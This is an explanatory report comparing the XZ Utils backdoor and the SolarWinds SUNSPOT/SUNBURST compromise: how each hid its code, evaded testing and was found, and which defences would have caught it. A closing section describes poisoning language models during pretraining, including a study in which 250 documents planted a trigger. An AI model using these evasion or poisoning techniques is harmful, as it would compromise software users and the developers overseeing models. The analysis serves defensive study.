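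Lins and colleagues believe the request helped Jia Tan avoid detection. It probably made little difference to the backdoor in 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, because the fuzzing service would have tested a clean library even with ifunc enabled. The fuzzers also tested the decompressor and didn't run sshd. The change may have helped Jia Tan in another way, because fuzzing the ifunc code could have uncovered ordinary bugs, and Collin might then have removed the feature before it could be used in the attack.

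Valgrind came closest to exposing the backdoor. It tracks how a running program uses memory and reports operations that look wrong. The backdoor's entry code ran in any program that loaded the library, so Valgrind could detect problems in programs unrelated to sshd. Jia Tan had written the code for a particular arrangement of temporary data in memory, but some builds arranged the data differently. On 4 March people using Red Hat's distributions began to see Valgrind errors, which pointed to the function where the backdoor started. One of Fedora's packagers also saw the errors in his own projects.

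A real bug made the Valgrind errors easier to explain away. Version 5.6.0 had been crashing on Gentoo since the day of its release. Cox attributes the crashes to a fault in the ifunc code, since the backdoor was not active on Gentoo. Jia Tan committed genuine fixes on 5 March. On 8 March Jia Tan committed a supposed fix for the Valgrind errors, which Cox calls a misdirection. The real fix came on 9 March, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files that held the backdoor. In the commit message, Jia Tan said that the original files had used random data from a personal computer and that the new ones used a fixed seed, or starting value, so that others could reproduce them.

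Jia Tan published 5.6.1 the same day. People who had reported the errors now had a plausible cause and an apparent fix. They could have tested Jia Tan's explanation directly by asking for the program that generated the test files and trying to recreate them. Nobody seems to have done so, perhaps because the project had accepted handmade test files for years.

### The disabled sandbox check

Jia Tan made another malicious change that anyone could have read. Landlock is a Linux feature that lets a program give up access to files it doesn't need, which limits the damage if a malicious input takes control of the program. Build tools often detect such features by compiling a few lines of code that use them. The tool turns the feature on if the code compiles and otherwise treats the feature as unavailable on that system.

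Jia Tan put a single full stop at the start of a line in this test code. This stopped the code from compiling, so the build tool always treated Landlock as missing. The build continued without that protection and gave no error. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* lists this change among the ways Jia Tan abused commit access.

Cox dates the change that added the full stop to 28 February, but the repository record that Loganaden Velvindron posted to the security mailing list dates it to 26 February. Przymus and Durieux also give the earlier date, as does Securelist. Version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February, so of the two backdoored releases, only 5.6.1 could have contained the fault. According to Cox, the record lists Collin as the person who committed the change, and he may have overlooked the full stop. Collin removed it on 30 March, the day after Freund's public message.

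The purpose of the fault is unclear. Cox notes that the xz command uses Landlock and liblzma doesn't, so the fault can't have helped the attack on sshd. XZ Utils also supports two build systems. The fault was in the settings for CMake and the backdoor entered through the other one, so packages with the backdoor would have had an intact Landlock check. Jia Tan may have been preparing a different attack through the xz command, but nobody has found one.

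A simple remedy for this kind of fault would be for the build tool to distinguish test code that fails because the system lacks a feature from test code that is invalid. Przymus and Durieux report that CMake's developers considered making their check stricter after the attack, and that Autoconf, the tool that generates configure scripts, was gaining syntax checks for such code.

### Building from the repository

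Distributions that built XZ Utils from its repository would have escaped the backdoor, because the altered script was never in it, as the Tukaani statement confirms. On 28 March, Arch Linux changed its package to build from the repository, and the operating system Haiku made a similar change two days later. Alexander Patrakov posted Arch's new build instructions to the mailing list. They specify a version in the repository and checksums of its contents. GitHub had disabled the repository by then, but Patrakov got files with the same checksums from a mirror.

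This would have been a considerable change for Debian. In a preliminary study, Lins and colleagues examined about 61 packages that popular Debian server software depends on. Only 10 used archives generated automatically from a repository. For nine, the researchers couldn't identify the exact origin of the code. The rest, about 42, used separate release archives or came through another channel. Debian's tools already support working from a project's repository, but some projects don't have a public one. The maintainer of the mail server Postfix, for example, has said he would never share his code before releasing it.

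Jia Tan, who had commit access, could also have adapted by putting the altered script in the repository, where the packagers would have picked it up again. Anyone could then have read it, which would have been an improvement, but the Landlock fault suggests that public visibility is a limited safeguard. That fault, a single full stop, stayed in the public repository for 33 days, and people found it only once they were searching through Jia Tan's work. The extra lines in build-to-host.m4 were longer and stranger, so they might have attracted attention sooner, but they might equally have passed as more of the obscure code that fills most build scripts.

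### Comparing the archive with the repository

Comparing each archive with the repository would not have stopped Jia Tan from using the same method, but it would have exposed the result. When Collin checked Jia Tan's five earlier archives after the attack, the files that were in both the archives and the repository matched, except for updated translations and a generated list of changes. The PDF files were harder to verify because they contained their creation times. Two entries in the list of changes in 5.4.4 didn't match the repository's commit numbers because Jia Tan had prepared the last two commits in a different directory.

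Comparing only the files present in both the repository and the release archive would have missed build-to-host.m4, which existed only in the archive. A reviewer who looked for extra files would have found it among many legitimate ones. Comparing each extra file with the official copy from the project that supplies it would have revealed the tampering. Freund did this for build-to-host.m4 and reported that the suspicious line was absent from the original.

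Collin came close to this when he checked the 5.4.5 archive against one of his own. A similar comparison for 5.6.0 would probably have revealed the altered script. Collin might also have had to read through some harmless mismatches, caused by differences between his versions of the build tools and Jia Tan's. This work is tedious by hand but suits automation, since most of the differences are predictable. After the attack, developers created a tool called distro-backdoor-scanner to audit Linux packages.

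Lins and colleagues suggest making such comparisons unnecessary. An automated service could build every release archive from instructions stored in the repository, so no maintainer would build one on a personal computer. Reviewers could then work out from the instructions what the archive should contain. The researchers also propose that GitHub mark hand-uploaded files as less trustworthy. This would have reversed the situation with 5.6.0, whose hand-uploaded archives looked safer because they were signed.

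Transparency logs are public records of every file published in a project's name. A maintainer can use one to notice if a thief publishes a release with a stolen key. Jia Tan was an authorized maintainer with a legitimate key, so the backdoored releases would have looked ordinary in the log. It could have helped only if each entry also linked the release archive to a version of the repository and somebody checked that the two matched.

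### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if different people who start with the same source code and tools get bit-for-bit identical compiled programs. They can then detect tampering with the compiled program or with one of the machines that built it. Jia Tan knew about this practice, because according to Cox, Jia Tan's second patch to the XZ mailing list, in November 2021, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds.

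Reproducible builds, as usually practiced, would not have detected the backdoor. Lins and colleagues explain that a reproducible build doesn't help if it starts from a compromised archive. Every Debian builder who used the 5.6.1 archive could have produced the same backdoored library, and the matching results would have looked reassuring.

Reproducible builds could still have caught the backdoor if someone had built liblzma from both the archive and the repository and compared the results. Archives often contain extra files, but most of them shouldn't change the compiled library, so comparing builds turns up far fewer harmless differences than comparing source files. A difference in liblzma's machine code would have needed an explanation.

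The test would have had to run inside a Debian or RPM package build. On NixOS or a developer's own computer, the malicious script would have stopped, so a comparison would have found nothing. An attacker who expected such comparisons could also have written the script to detect them, much as Jia Tan's script detected a package build. To make that harder, testers would have to build both versions on the distribution's real build system.

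### Removing what the attack depended on

Some remedies would have removed the hiding places and connections that Jia Tan used. Lins and colleagues recommend that projects store the commands that generate test files, and run them when the tests begin, instead of storing the binary files themselves. Reviewers could then see how each file was made. Collin has kept one of Jia Tan's harmless test changes in case someone supplies proper files and a program that generates them. This rule would be easier to apply to new files than to XZ's many handmade ones.

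Collin also removed ifunc from version 5.6.2. According to the release notes, this was because the gain in speed was too small to justify the added complexity, not for security reasons. Collin could have declined the feature for the same reason in 2023, without suspecting anyone. Jia Tan would then have needed another way to run code while sshd was starting. Libraries have other ways to do this, so the refusal might only have delayed the attack.

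Running compression code in a separate process from the programs that use it would have been a stronger barrier. Lins and colleagues describe how Android and the major web browsers isolate risky components this way and give them few privileges. A backdoor in an isolated decompressor couldn't have reached sshd's table of functions, because the two would not have shared memory. The researchers consider the loss of speed manageable. The larger obstacle is labor, since each existing example needed a custom design, and they knew of no general tool that would let a small project isolate a library easily.

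## How the XZ backdoor was noticed

In March 2024 Andres Freund was measuring how much a colleague's change slowed down PostgreSQL, the database he works on. The difference was only 1 to 2%, and he thought repeated runs of the same test varied too much. He checked whether another program was using the processor, as he told Leventhal and Cantrill (2024) on their podcast, *Oxide and Friends*. He saw that sshd processes occasionally appeared and used a surprising amount of processor time.

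The machine was reachable from the internet, so strangers' programs kept trying to log in. These attempts failed at once because the usernames were wrong, and rejecting them should have taken almost no computing. Freund explained in a comment on the news site LWN, *A backdoor in xz* (andresfreund, 2024), that he hadn't felt any delay in his own logins. He measured the famous half-second delay only after he had become suspicious.

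Freund used a profiler called perf to record where sshd spent its time. Much of it went to code in liblzma that perf couldn't match to any named function. A failed login gives sshd no reason to compress anything. This looked familiar, but it took him a while to remember why. About a month earlier, after some package updates, Valgrind had reported memory errors in his automated tests of PostgreSQL. He had been about to travel and had silenced the warning. His shell history, the record of commands he had typed, showed what he had examined then, and the same names appeared in both investigations.

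Freund then timed a login with a username that didn't exist. It took 0.299 seconds with the clean library and 0.807 with the backdoored one. The login command used 0.202 seconds of processor time in both cases, so the extra half second passed while it waited for the server. He later found that he could reproduce the delay without a running server, by starting sshd with an option that made it exit immediately. This took about 0.5 seconds on his older machine, but about 0.01 seconds if he set TERM, one of the variables that made the backdoor stop.

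Finding the source of the code took longer. Freund first built the library from an archive that GitHub had generated from the repository, and the problem disappeared. He suspected that Debian's package maintainer had made a mistake, acted maliciously or been hacked. He had begun a report for Debian alone when he discovered that the XZ project's own release archives contained the extra line. The injected script referred to two test files, and Freund found that Jia Tan had added them. Jia Tan was also the project's security contact, so Freund reported the backdoor to Debian and a private list for distributions rather than to the project. He posted his public message only a few days after he first became certain that something was wrong.

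### The cause of the delay

sshd starts a fresh copy of itself for each incoming connection, so anything slow in its startup recurs at every login. The slow part was the backdoor's search through the symbol tables in memory for the functions it needed.

Analysts can usually search a compiled program's readable text for revealing names, but Jia Tan's code contained almost no readable text. *The amazingly scary xz sshd backdoor* (Zdrnja, 2024) describes how the code stored names in a radix tree, a structure that combines words with the same beginning. The backdoor recognized a function by following its name through the tree character by character. It did this for the symbols in all the libraries that sshd had loaded.

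Zdrnja thought these lookups were too fast to explain the delay. Freund, speaking a week later, agreed that sshd doesn't have an enormous number of symbols but said the matching routine used many processor cycles on every character. This fits his measurements, which showed the processor executing instructions almost the whole time and rarely waiting for memory. Zdrnja may have been thinking of a single lookup, while Freund had measured the total. Freund relied on other people's analysis for how the matching worked.

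The delay was an incidental signal, a side effect of a backdoor that someone notices while looking for something else. Freund believes he would have missed it if the attackers had hidden the names less thoroughly, because the search might then have taken less than a millisecond. He guesses that the delay would have been tens of milliseconds if they had kept the disguise but looked up only the few functions they needed at startup. He wondered whether less experienced people had overused techniques that experts had built for them.

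The defense that makes sshd's function table read-only also contributed. It forced the backdoor to run before it could easily call normal library functions, which required elaborate code. Freund had been skeptical of defenses that slow programs down and that attackers can get around, but he valued them more after XZ because getting around them may produce something that people notice.

### Earlier warnings from Valgrind

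Early on 4 March, Scott (2024) reported in *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* that about 130 of roughly 1,000 automated tests of Performance Co-Pilot, a system-monitoring toolkit, had started failing over the weekend. The failures were on Rawhide, Fedora's development edition. Scott suspected liblzma because Rawhide had just received a new version of it.

Richard Jones, whom Jia Tan had been emailing about Fedora, couldn't reproduce the errors with XZ's own tests that morning. By the afternoon he had seen them in another project and reduced the problem to a one-line program that only loaded liblzma. Valgrind reported 112 errors in it. Within two hours he had rebuilt Fedora's packages with ifunc disabled, which stopped the errors.

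This was a very good lead because the test program did nothing itself, so the fault had to occur while it loaded its libraries, and Valgrind's report showed the function where the backdoor began. But Jones and his colleagues were treating the problem as a bug, so they followed normal packaging practice and told the maintainer, Jia Tan, as Jones (2024) recounted on a Fedora mailing list. When 5.6.1 came out on 9 March, Jones recorded the bug as fixed and credited Jia Tan's false fix of the day before, not the new backdoor files.

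Another developer, Mark Wielaard, read the false fix after the disclosure and doubted that he would have found it suspicious. He could see no real reason why the supposed fault should appear only under Valgrind, but Valgrind has a known problem with ifunc, so the explanation wasn't absurd.

Jones's workaround had also disabled the backdoor, because Jia Tan's script stopped if ifunc was off. Fedora 40 was in its beta freeze and kept version 5.6.0 with the workaround, which explains why the exploit did not seem to work there. The future Fedora 41 received version 5.6.1 with ifunc enabled again, so it included the backdoor, which no longer caused the errors.

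Freund had seen the errors because he compiled his test programs with frame pointers, which help a profiler tell which function called which. Frame pointers changed the memory layout that the backdoor relied on. Fedora also used them by default. When Freund reread his old Valgrind report, he concluded that it would have been enough to reveal the problem, since it showed calls passing from program startup into liblzma. He also doubted that he would have found the backdoor if Debian had already adopted 5.6.1. According to Cox, Debian's unstable edition had 5.6.0 from 26 February and moved to 5.6.1 on 27 March, the day before Freund's private report.

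### The pending change to systemd

The systemd change that would have cut the link between sshd and liblzma was meant to make the initial boot system smaller by leaving out rarely used libraries, according to the proposal that Solar Designer quotes. It was unrelated to this investigation. bluca (2024), in *A backdoor in xz*, explained that libsystemd would load a compression library only when it had to read a log file compressed in that format. The change was due in systemd's next release.

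Lennart Poettering, a lead developer of systemd, warned that sshd could still load liblzma through libselinux, a security library. Solar Designer found no such connection on the few systems he checked. He added that that route would have loaded liblzma too late for this backdoor to work, though an attacker could have written a different backdoor.

Several people have suggested that the proposed change to systemd made Jia Tan hurry. Freund thought so partly because the test files appeared less than a day before the release of 5.6.0. The dates give this limited support, since 5.6.0 came out on 24 February, five days before the proposal. Cox mentions that people were discussing reducing systemd's dependencies in late January, but according to Collin's notes, the first preparatory commit was made on 22 January. The proposal itself could have sped up only the release of 5.6.1 and the later requests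 to distributions.

If the change had arrived first, sshd would no longer have loaded liblzma, so Freund would not have seen the unusual processor use. The backdoor could then have remained in the library until the attackers found another route.

### What made the anomaly usable

Many programs use more processor time than they should, and Freund says people seldom seem to care. He could pursue this case because he knew how much processor time to expect. He had disabled password logins on the machine, and rejecting an unknown username takes little time. With passwords enabled, he says, he could plausibly have blamed the load on cryptography and returned to his benchmark.

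He could also reproduce the anomaly whenever he wanted. With the short sshd command, he could make the backdoor run or stop by changing one variable while keeping the machine and the library the same.

Ordinary profiling was too coarse to explain the difference between the runs, and the backdoor interfered with Andres Freund's debugger. He found where the runs diverged by using a feature of Intel processors that he had used only a handful of times before, which records the exact path a program takes while barely slowing it down.

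Freund could trace the injection to the test files because the source was readable, but only after he knew where to look. Reading the source alone would probably not have revealed the backdoor. Jones thought Fedora's packagers would have been very unlikely to find the injection even after days of inspecting the archive, and Freund suspects nobody would have noticed it in the repository either.

### Was it luck?

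Freund wrote that the discovery "really required a lot of coincidences". He might not have looked during other release cycles, when he spent more time reviewing code than measuring performance. His server had slower processor cores than his laptop and he had turned off their temporary speed boost, which made the load more obvious. Cantrill was less willing to call it luck, because Freund had chosen to investigate something that others would have ignored. Both are partly right, because Freund's habits made him more likely to find the backdoor, but he was lucky that the version on his machine was slow and faulty.

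In *XZ Utils Backdoor*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier says he believes similar operations have already succeeded, given how lucky this discovery was. His argument addresses a selection effect, since people can study only the cases that came to light. Review, testing and packaging checks failed to stop this backdoor, but we can't tell from this case how many others exist. We would expect a single public discovery if attackers had planted one backdoor and defenders could find them all, but also if attackers had planted 100 and defenders could find 1%.

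Well-known cases also overrepresent the failures of planned checks, because there is usually no famous incident to study when a reviewer rejects a strange patch or a maintainer ignores a pushy stranger. *Backdoors are an everyone problem* quotes an announcement by the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, that it had intercepted a similar takeover attempt. This supports Schneier's belief that XZ was not the only attempt, but people stopped this one.

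The coincidences are weaker evidence of luck than they seem, because they describe only the path that led to the discovery. Suppose 1,000 people running pre-release software each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a backdoor. The chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, but whoever did would still remember an unlikely series of events.

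On this view, the users of Debian unstable and Fedora Rawhide are a detection system, though nobody assigned them to be one. They run new versions on varied machines before those versions reach the stable editions, and in this case they found two separate signs of trouble within five weeks. The system's weakness was in how people interpreted the signs. Scott, Jones and Freund all saw the Valgrind errors, but none of them recognized an attack until Freund also saw the processor use. The 1,000 people in the calculation also wouldn't be independent in practice, because Jia Tan could have removed the delay for all of them with one optimization.

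Freund doubts that the backdoor would otherwise have gone unnoticed for years, and thinks someone would most likely have found it by tracing a break-in back to it. But he also says the outcome could have been very different if a later version had reduced the delay to a few milliseconds.

Evidence that other users had independently started investigating slow sshd processes in March 2024 would support the idea of a detection system. Finding backdoors that had survived for years in stable releases would support Schneier's view. If an audit of old releases found nothing, that would be evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the audit could detect.

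A more direct test would put harmless faults into pre-release packages, with the distributions' consent, and count how many people reported and correctly explained them. A natural first fault would be half a second of extra processor time. This would measure the detection rate for side effects of that size, but not for backdoors without side effects.

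## The SolarWinds compromise compared with XZ

SolarWinds is an American company that makes tools for managing computer networks. Many large companies and US government agencies use its Orion software to monitor their systems. In 2020 intruders planted a backdoor in Orion updates, which SolarWinds then signed and offered on its website. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded them. The same attackers also broke into the security firm FireEye. Nobody recognized the backdoor until that December, when FireEye analyzed the software and named the backdoor SUNBURST.

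Much of the public account comes from companies with a stake in it. SolarWinds had a reputation to protect, the security firm CrowdStrike was working for SolarWinds when it published its analysis, and FireEye and Microsoft sell security products. CrowdStrike, FireEye and Microsoft released technical details that outsiders could check against copies of the files, but the number of victims and the date the intruders arrived are harder for outsiders to check.

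### Preparations inside SolarWinds

SolarWinds has moved its date for the start of the intrusion earlier. The January 2021 timeline in its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* begins with suspicious activity in September 2019. Around May 2021, the company reported evidence that the intruders had been using its development systems and email since January 2019 or earlier.

SolarWinds could not establish how the intruders first got in. It thought they had most likely exploited an unknown flaw in another supplier's product, guessed passwords, or deceived an employee, for example with a phishing email. Once inside, they used stolen credentials, read some employees' email and moved files that the company believes contained source code for Orion and other products.

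In October 2019 the attackers tested their method with harmless code. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate, the compromised DLL file that started a sophisticated cyberattack* (Solorigate is Microsoft's name for the backdoor) describes the test code as empty classes, which are named containers for code with nothing in them. SolarWinds sent this code to customers in an update, according to Krebs on Security (2021). Kevin Mandia, FireEye's chief executive, called the test a dry run at the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Hearing on the Hack of U.S. Networks by a Foreign Adversary* (2021).

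The trial showed the attackers that they could get a change into the finished product without anyone objecting. It also gave SolarWinds a chance to catch them about four months before the backdoor was ready, because the released software no longer matched its source. To catch them, someone would have had to compare the two and take the added class seriously even though it was empty.

### How SUNSPOT altered the build

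SolarWinds keeps Orion's source code private, compiles it on its own build servers and gives customers the compiled files. The attackers installed a program called SUNSPOT on a build server to change the source code as the server compiled it. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* dates the program to 20 February 2020, based on a timestamp inside it. In SolarWinds' timeline, the attackers began inserting SUNBURST on the same day.

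SUNSPOT started whenever the server did. Every second, it looked for MSBuild, the Microsoft program that managed the compilation, and read from memory which project MSBuild was working on. If the project was Orion, SUNSPOT backed up one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and replaced it with a version containing SUNBURST. The compiler read the altered file as part of a normal build. When MSBuild exited, SUNSPOT restored the original and deleted the backup.

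A developer who opened the file before or after the build would have seen the correct text. The project's history would not have revealed the change either, because the attackers, according to SolarWinds, never altered the source repository. Some early reports suggested otherwise, including The Hacker News (2020), which quoted the security firm ReversingLabs as saying that the attackers had directly modified the affected library's source code. That was true in the sense that the compiler read altered source, but the compiled product alone can't show whether an alteration was stored in the repository or existed only during the build.

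The attackers took care to avoid a failed build, which developers would have investigated. Before making the swap, SUNSPOT used a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, to check that InventoryManager.cs was the version the attackers expected. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited the file, SUNSPOT would not have replaced it, and the release would have been clean until the attackers updated SUNSPOT. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings for the lines they added and included a way to stop SUNSPOT safely, because killing it halfway through a swap could have left the altered file on the server.

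Jia Tan's code was careless by comparison, since it caused Valgrind errors. But Jia Tan had less control over how the code was built, because distributions built XZ Utils with many different settings. The SolarWinds intruders had to fool only one company's build system, which they had been able to study for a year.

SolarWinds signed the compiled library as usual. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) analyzes a copy with a valid signature dated 24 March 2020 and reports several backdoored updates signed from March to May. In June the attackers, still undetected by SolarWinds, removed their code from the build environment. This kept the backdoor out of later releases but did not affect copies that customers had already installed.

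### SUNBURST's dormancy and choice of victims

SUNBURST had almost 4,000 lines of code, by Microsoft's count. The attackers named its main class OrionImprovementBusinessLayer, which resembled the names around it. They started the code from a function that Orion already ran regularly, and ran it in parallel so that it didn't interrupt Orion's own work.

The backdoor did nothing until its file was 12 to 14 days old, with the exact threshold chosen at random. That range appears in both FireEye's and Microsoft's detailed analyses of the code, although FireEye's summary describes a dormant period of up to two weeks and the summary in Microsoft's *Deep dive into the Solorigate second-stage activation* (2021) describes one of at least two weeks. A customer who tested the update on a separate machine for a week before approving it would have seen no suspicious network traffic.

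After the wait, SUNBURST checked where it was running. It continued only if the machine belonged to an organization's network domain, and it stopped if the domain's name contained "solarwinds" or looked like that of a test network. It also looked for analysis tools and security products. *Malware Analysis Report*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirms that certain security software prevented SUNBURST from running. FireEye found that SUNBURST could disable some security services through the system's settings and try again later.

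The check for SolarWinds' own domain kept the backdoor away from the developers best able to explain any strange behavior, much as the packaging condition did in XZ.

If all the checks passed, SUNBURST looked up the internet address for a name that included the victim's domain name in encoded form. This let the attackers see which organization they had reached before deciding what to do. Some replies made SUNBURST shut down permanently. Others directed it to a server, where it would take commands to run programs, read and write files or restart the machine. The trigger was therefore the reply directing SUNBURST to that server, which the attackers sent to the organizations they chose, and the commands were the payload. SUNBURST disguised this traffic as coming from the Orion Improvement Program, a legitimate SolarWinds service.

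Victim counts vary because people have counted different things. SolarWinds' figure of up to 18,000 is the number of customers who downloaded an affected version. Some of them never installed it, and others installed it on servers with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds estimated from a sample of address-lookup records that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST. Mandia told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the implant had compromised over 17,000 companies, but he compared this first stage to opening a window without yet entering the house. For the second stage, he cited about 60 victims known to Microsoft and about 100 known to the government.

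CyberScoop puts the total at nine US government agencies and roughly 100 companies. This is slightly more than SolarWinds' estimate, but the two may be compatible. Senator Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, pointed out that investigators had also found victims of the campaign who didn't use SolarWinds software. If the attackers pursued about 100 of the 18,000 recipients, that is roughly one in 180.

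Microsoft estimates that the attackers spent about a month selecting victims and preparing separate tools for each, and began working inside victims' networks as early as May. They stole passwords and other credentials, logged in as employees, and read email and documents. FireEye observed that they routinely removed their backdoors once they had a legitimate way in, so an organization that searched its network for malicious programs in the autumn might have found little besides the SolarWinds update, which it trusted.

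### How FireEye found the backdoor

In late November 2020, FireEye received an alert that a second phone had been registered to receive login codes for an employee's account. Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*, told two House committees that such alerts are common when a popular new phone comes out. He recalled in Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia* that this one had a severity rating of zero. FireEye asked the employee about it anyway and learned that he had not registered a new phone and that someone else was logging in as him.

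The intruders had been in FireEye's network for several months by then, according to Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network*. Mandia said they might be active for three hours one day and not return for a week. They used valid credentials and connected mostly from internet addresses in the victim's own country, at a time when many employees were working from home.

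FireEye assigned about 100 people to the investigation. On 8 December it announced that the attackers had stolen the tools it used to test customers' security, but it still didn't know how they had got in. After the investigators had exhausted every other lead, the earliest remaining evidence was on a SolarWinds server. They then had to work through an update of 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and more than a million lines of assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. Mandia told the senators that this was "the last place you'd look for an intrusion".

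FireEye informed SolarWinds on 12 December and published its report the next day. With help from Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy, it used a feature it had found in SUNBURST's code to disable the backdoor. This did not remove the attackers from networks where they already had other means of access.

The attackers registered the second phone after they had used the backdoor to enter, so it was not an incidental signal like the XZ login delay. SUNBURST itself seems to have given FireEye no reason for suspicion before the investigators analyzed it. If the attackers had left FireEye alone, or had registered the phone during the rush for a new phone model, the backdoor might have remained hidden for much longer. Warner wondered whether everyone would still have been unaware of it.

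SolarWinds later identified two customer support cases that may have involved SUNBURST. SolarWinds, the customer and two outside security companies had investigated the first without finding the cause. The second arrived in November, the month of FireEye's alert. These cases resemble the Valgrind errors in XZ, which packagers investigated competently as an ordinary bug. FireEye had an advantage because it could find out what its alert meant by asking one employee one question. The answer ruled out an accidental software fault, so from then on the investigators knew they were looking for an intruder.

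### Attribution and the SEC case

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told the senators that substantial evidence pointed to Russia's foreign intelligence agency and none pointed elsewhere. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said at the same hearing that his company could not confirm the US government's view that the attackers were probably Russian, but had no information that contradicted it. In May 2022 FireEye's researchers added a note to their original report attributing the activity to APT29, their name for a hacking group they already tracked.

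Smith also estimated that at least 1,000 engineers had worked on the operation, which was a guess based on the engineering steps Microsoft had seen. SolarWinds and its suppliers had an interest in describing the attackers as exceptionally capable, because that makes the failure to stop them easier to excuse. The design of SUNSPOT does support the claim that the attackers were careful and patient.

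The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. It alleged that they had misled investors about the company's security practices and then played down the attack, according to Mondaq's *SEC Dismisses SolarWinds Lawsuit*. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. He rejected the SEC's attempt to apply a law on internal accounting controls to cybersecurity but allowed some narrower fraud claims about the company's statements to continue.

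The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025). On 20 November they asked instead to end the case with prejudice, which bars the SEC from bringing the same claims again. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says that the agency made the decision at its discretion and that the decision doesn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. The court approved the request, as NYU Law's *Defendant Name* records. SolarWinds and Brown admitted no wrongdoing, and the remaining fraud claims never reached a verdict.

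A trial might have revealed more about what SolarWinds knew about its weaknesses. But the dispute was about what the company had told investors, so even a verdict against it might not have established how the intruders first got in.

### The two attacks side by side

| | XZ Utils | SolarWinds Orion |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | A false persona who became a maintainer | An intrusion into the company's network, by an unknown method |
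| What reviewers could see | Most of the backdoor, disguised as test files, but not the altered build script | The original source file, except during a build |
| Where source and release artifact diverged | In the release archive, before distributions compiled it | On the build server, during compilation |
| Signature | Genuine, made by Jia Tan | Genuine, made by SolarWinds |
| Dormancy conditions | A Debian or RPM build, a program that looked like a working server, and a command signed with the attacker's key | A wait of 12 to 14 days, no sign of a test network or certain security tools, and a reply from the attackers |
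| Time from release to discovery | 33 days, from 24 February to 28 March 2024 | About 260 days, from late March to 12 December 2020 |
| Signal | Unexpected processor use by the login server | A second phone registered to an employee's account |
| Discoverer | Andres Freund, who was measuring database performance | FireEye, which was investigating its own breach |

In both attacks, users received software that differed from what the developers had reviewed, through a channel they had good reason to trust. The signatures were genuine, so checking them would not have revealed the change. Both backdoors also checked their environment before activating, so anyone testing the software in the wrong environment would have seen normal behavior.

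Jia Tan worked in public for more than two years and received each permission from someone entitled to give it, whereas the SolarWinds intruders took over access that other people already had. Stricter checks on new maintainers would not have helped SolarWinds, because the intruders were using the passwords of existing employees. Jia Tan was the rightful user of the account, so stronger login protection would not have stopped the XZ attack.

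SUNBURST remained undiscovered about eight times as long as the XZ backdoor. One reason may be that fewer people had anything to notice. The XZ backdoor slowed the login server on every machine where it was active. SUNBURST was on far more machines that mattered, but for most recipients it made at most a few disguised network connections. Only the roughly 100 organizations the attackers chose had an intruder to detect. Having many users therefore protects much less against a backdoor that selects its victims and has no obvious side effects.

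Freund could trace the fault to particular files in a public repository, while Orion's customers had only compiled files. This difference may also have mattered, but it is smaller than it seems, because Orion's compiled files keep much of the original structure. CrowdStrike compared SUNBURST's source with code recovered from the compiled library and found them almost the same. Anyone with the right free tools could have read the backdoor in fairly clear form. FireEye's difficulty was deciding which product to examine and then finding the right place among thousands of files.

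Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference contributed. The comparison also depends on the date from which detection time is measured. SUNBURST went undetected for about seven months if the count starts in May, when the attackers probably began working inside victims' networks.

### Which comparison would have exposed each attack

Reproducible builds are much better suited to detecting the SolarWinds attack than the XZ backdoor, where the tampering was already in the archive that builders started from. At SolarWinds, the stored source was clean, and the SUNSPOT malware on the build server introduced the tampering during compilation. If the build was otherwise reproducible, a second server without SUNSPOT would have compiled a different library from the same source, and comparing the two would have revealed the discrepancy.

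SolarWinds has adopted a version of this defense. It now builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results. To repeat the attack, intruders would have to tamper with all three in the same way. The company also scans its source code automatically for flaws and has testers try to break into its products. A scan of the repository would have missed SUNBURST because the malicious code was never in the repository, and a short test of the finished product would probably have ended before the backdoor became active.

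The three environments still build from the same source, so a backdoor there would produce three matching builds. The intruders had apparently been inside SolarWinds for over a year before they deployed SUNBURST, and with the right stolen credentials they might have been able to put the backdoor in the repository. SolarWinds' programmers could then have seen the code, a risk the attackers seem to have preferred to avoid. Jia Tan took that risk by putting most of the XZ backdoor in the repository, and review didn't catch it.

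## How planted behavior enters datasets and models

An attacker can plant a backdoor in an AI model before training by changing the data, or afterward by changing the weights. Some attacks require only the ability to publish a web page, while others require the ability to edit the developer's stored files. Each method has a rough counterpart in the XZ or SolarWinds attack.

### Public web text

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, uses text mostly from the web. Anyone can publish a web page, so an attacker can offer text for pretraining without anyone's permission. The closest software counterpart is sending a patch to a mailing list, but a maintainer reads a patch before accepting it, while nobody reads most pretraining text.

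Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the success of an attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training text. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights), and used about 260 billion tokens for the largest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in the training data and trained each configuration three times.

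Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. The attack succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an increase of 50 as a success, and 250 documents produced increases of more than 200 at every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. The researchers suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the extra clean text in their training data.

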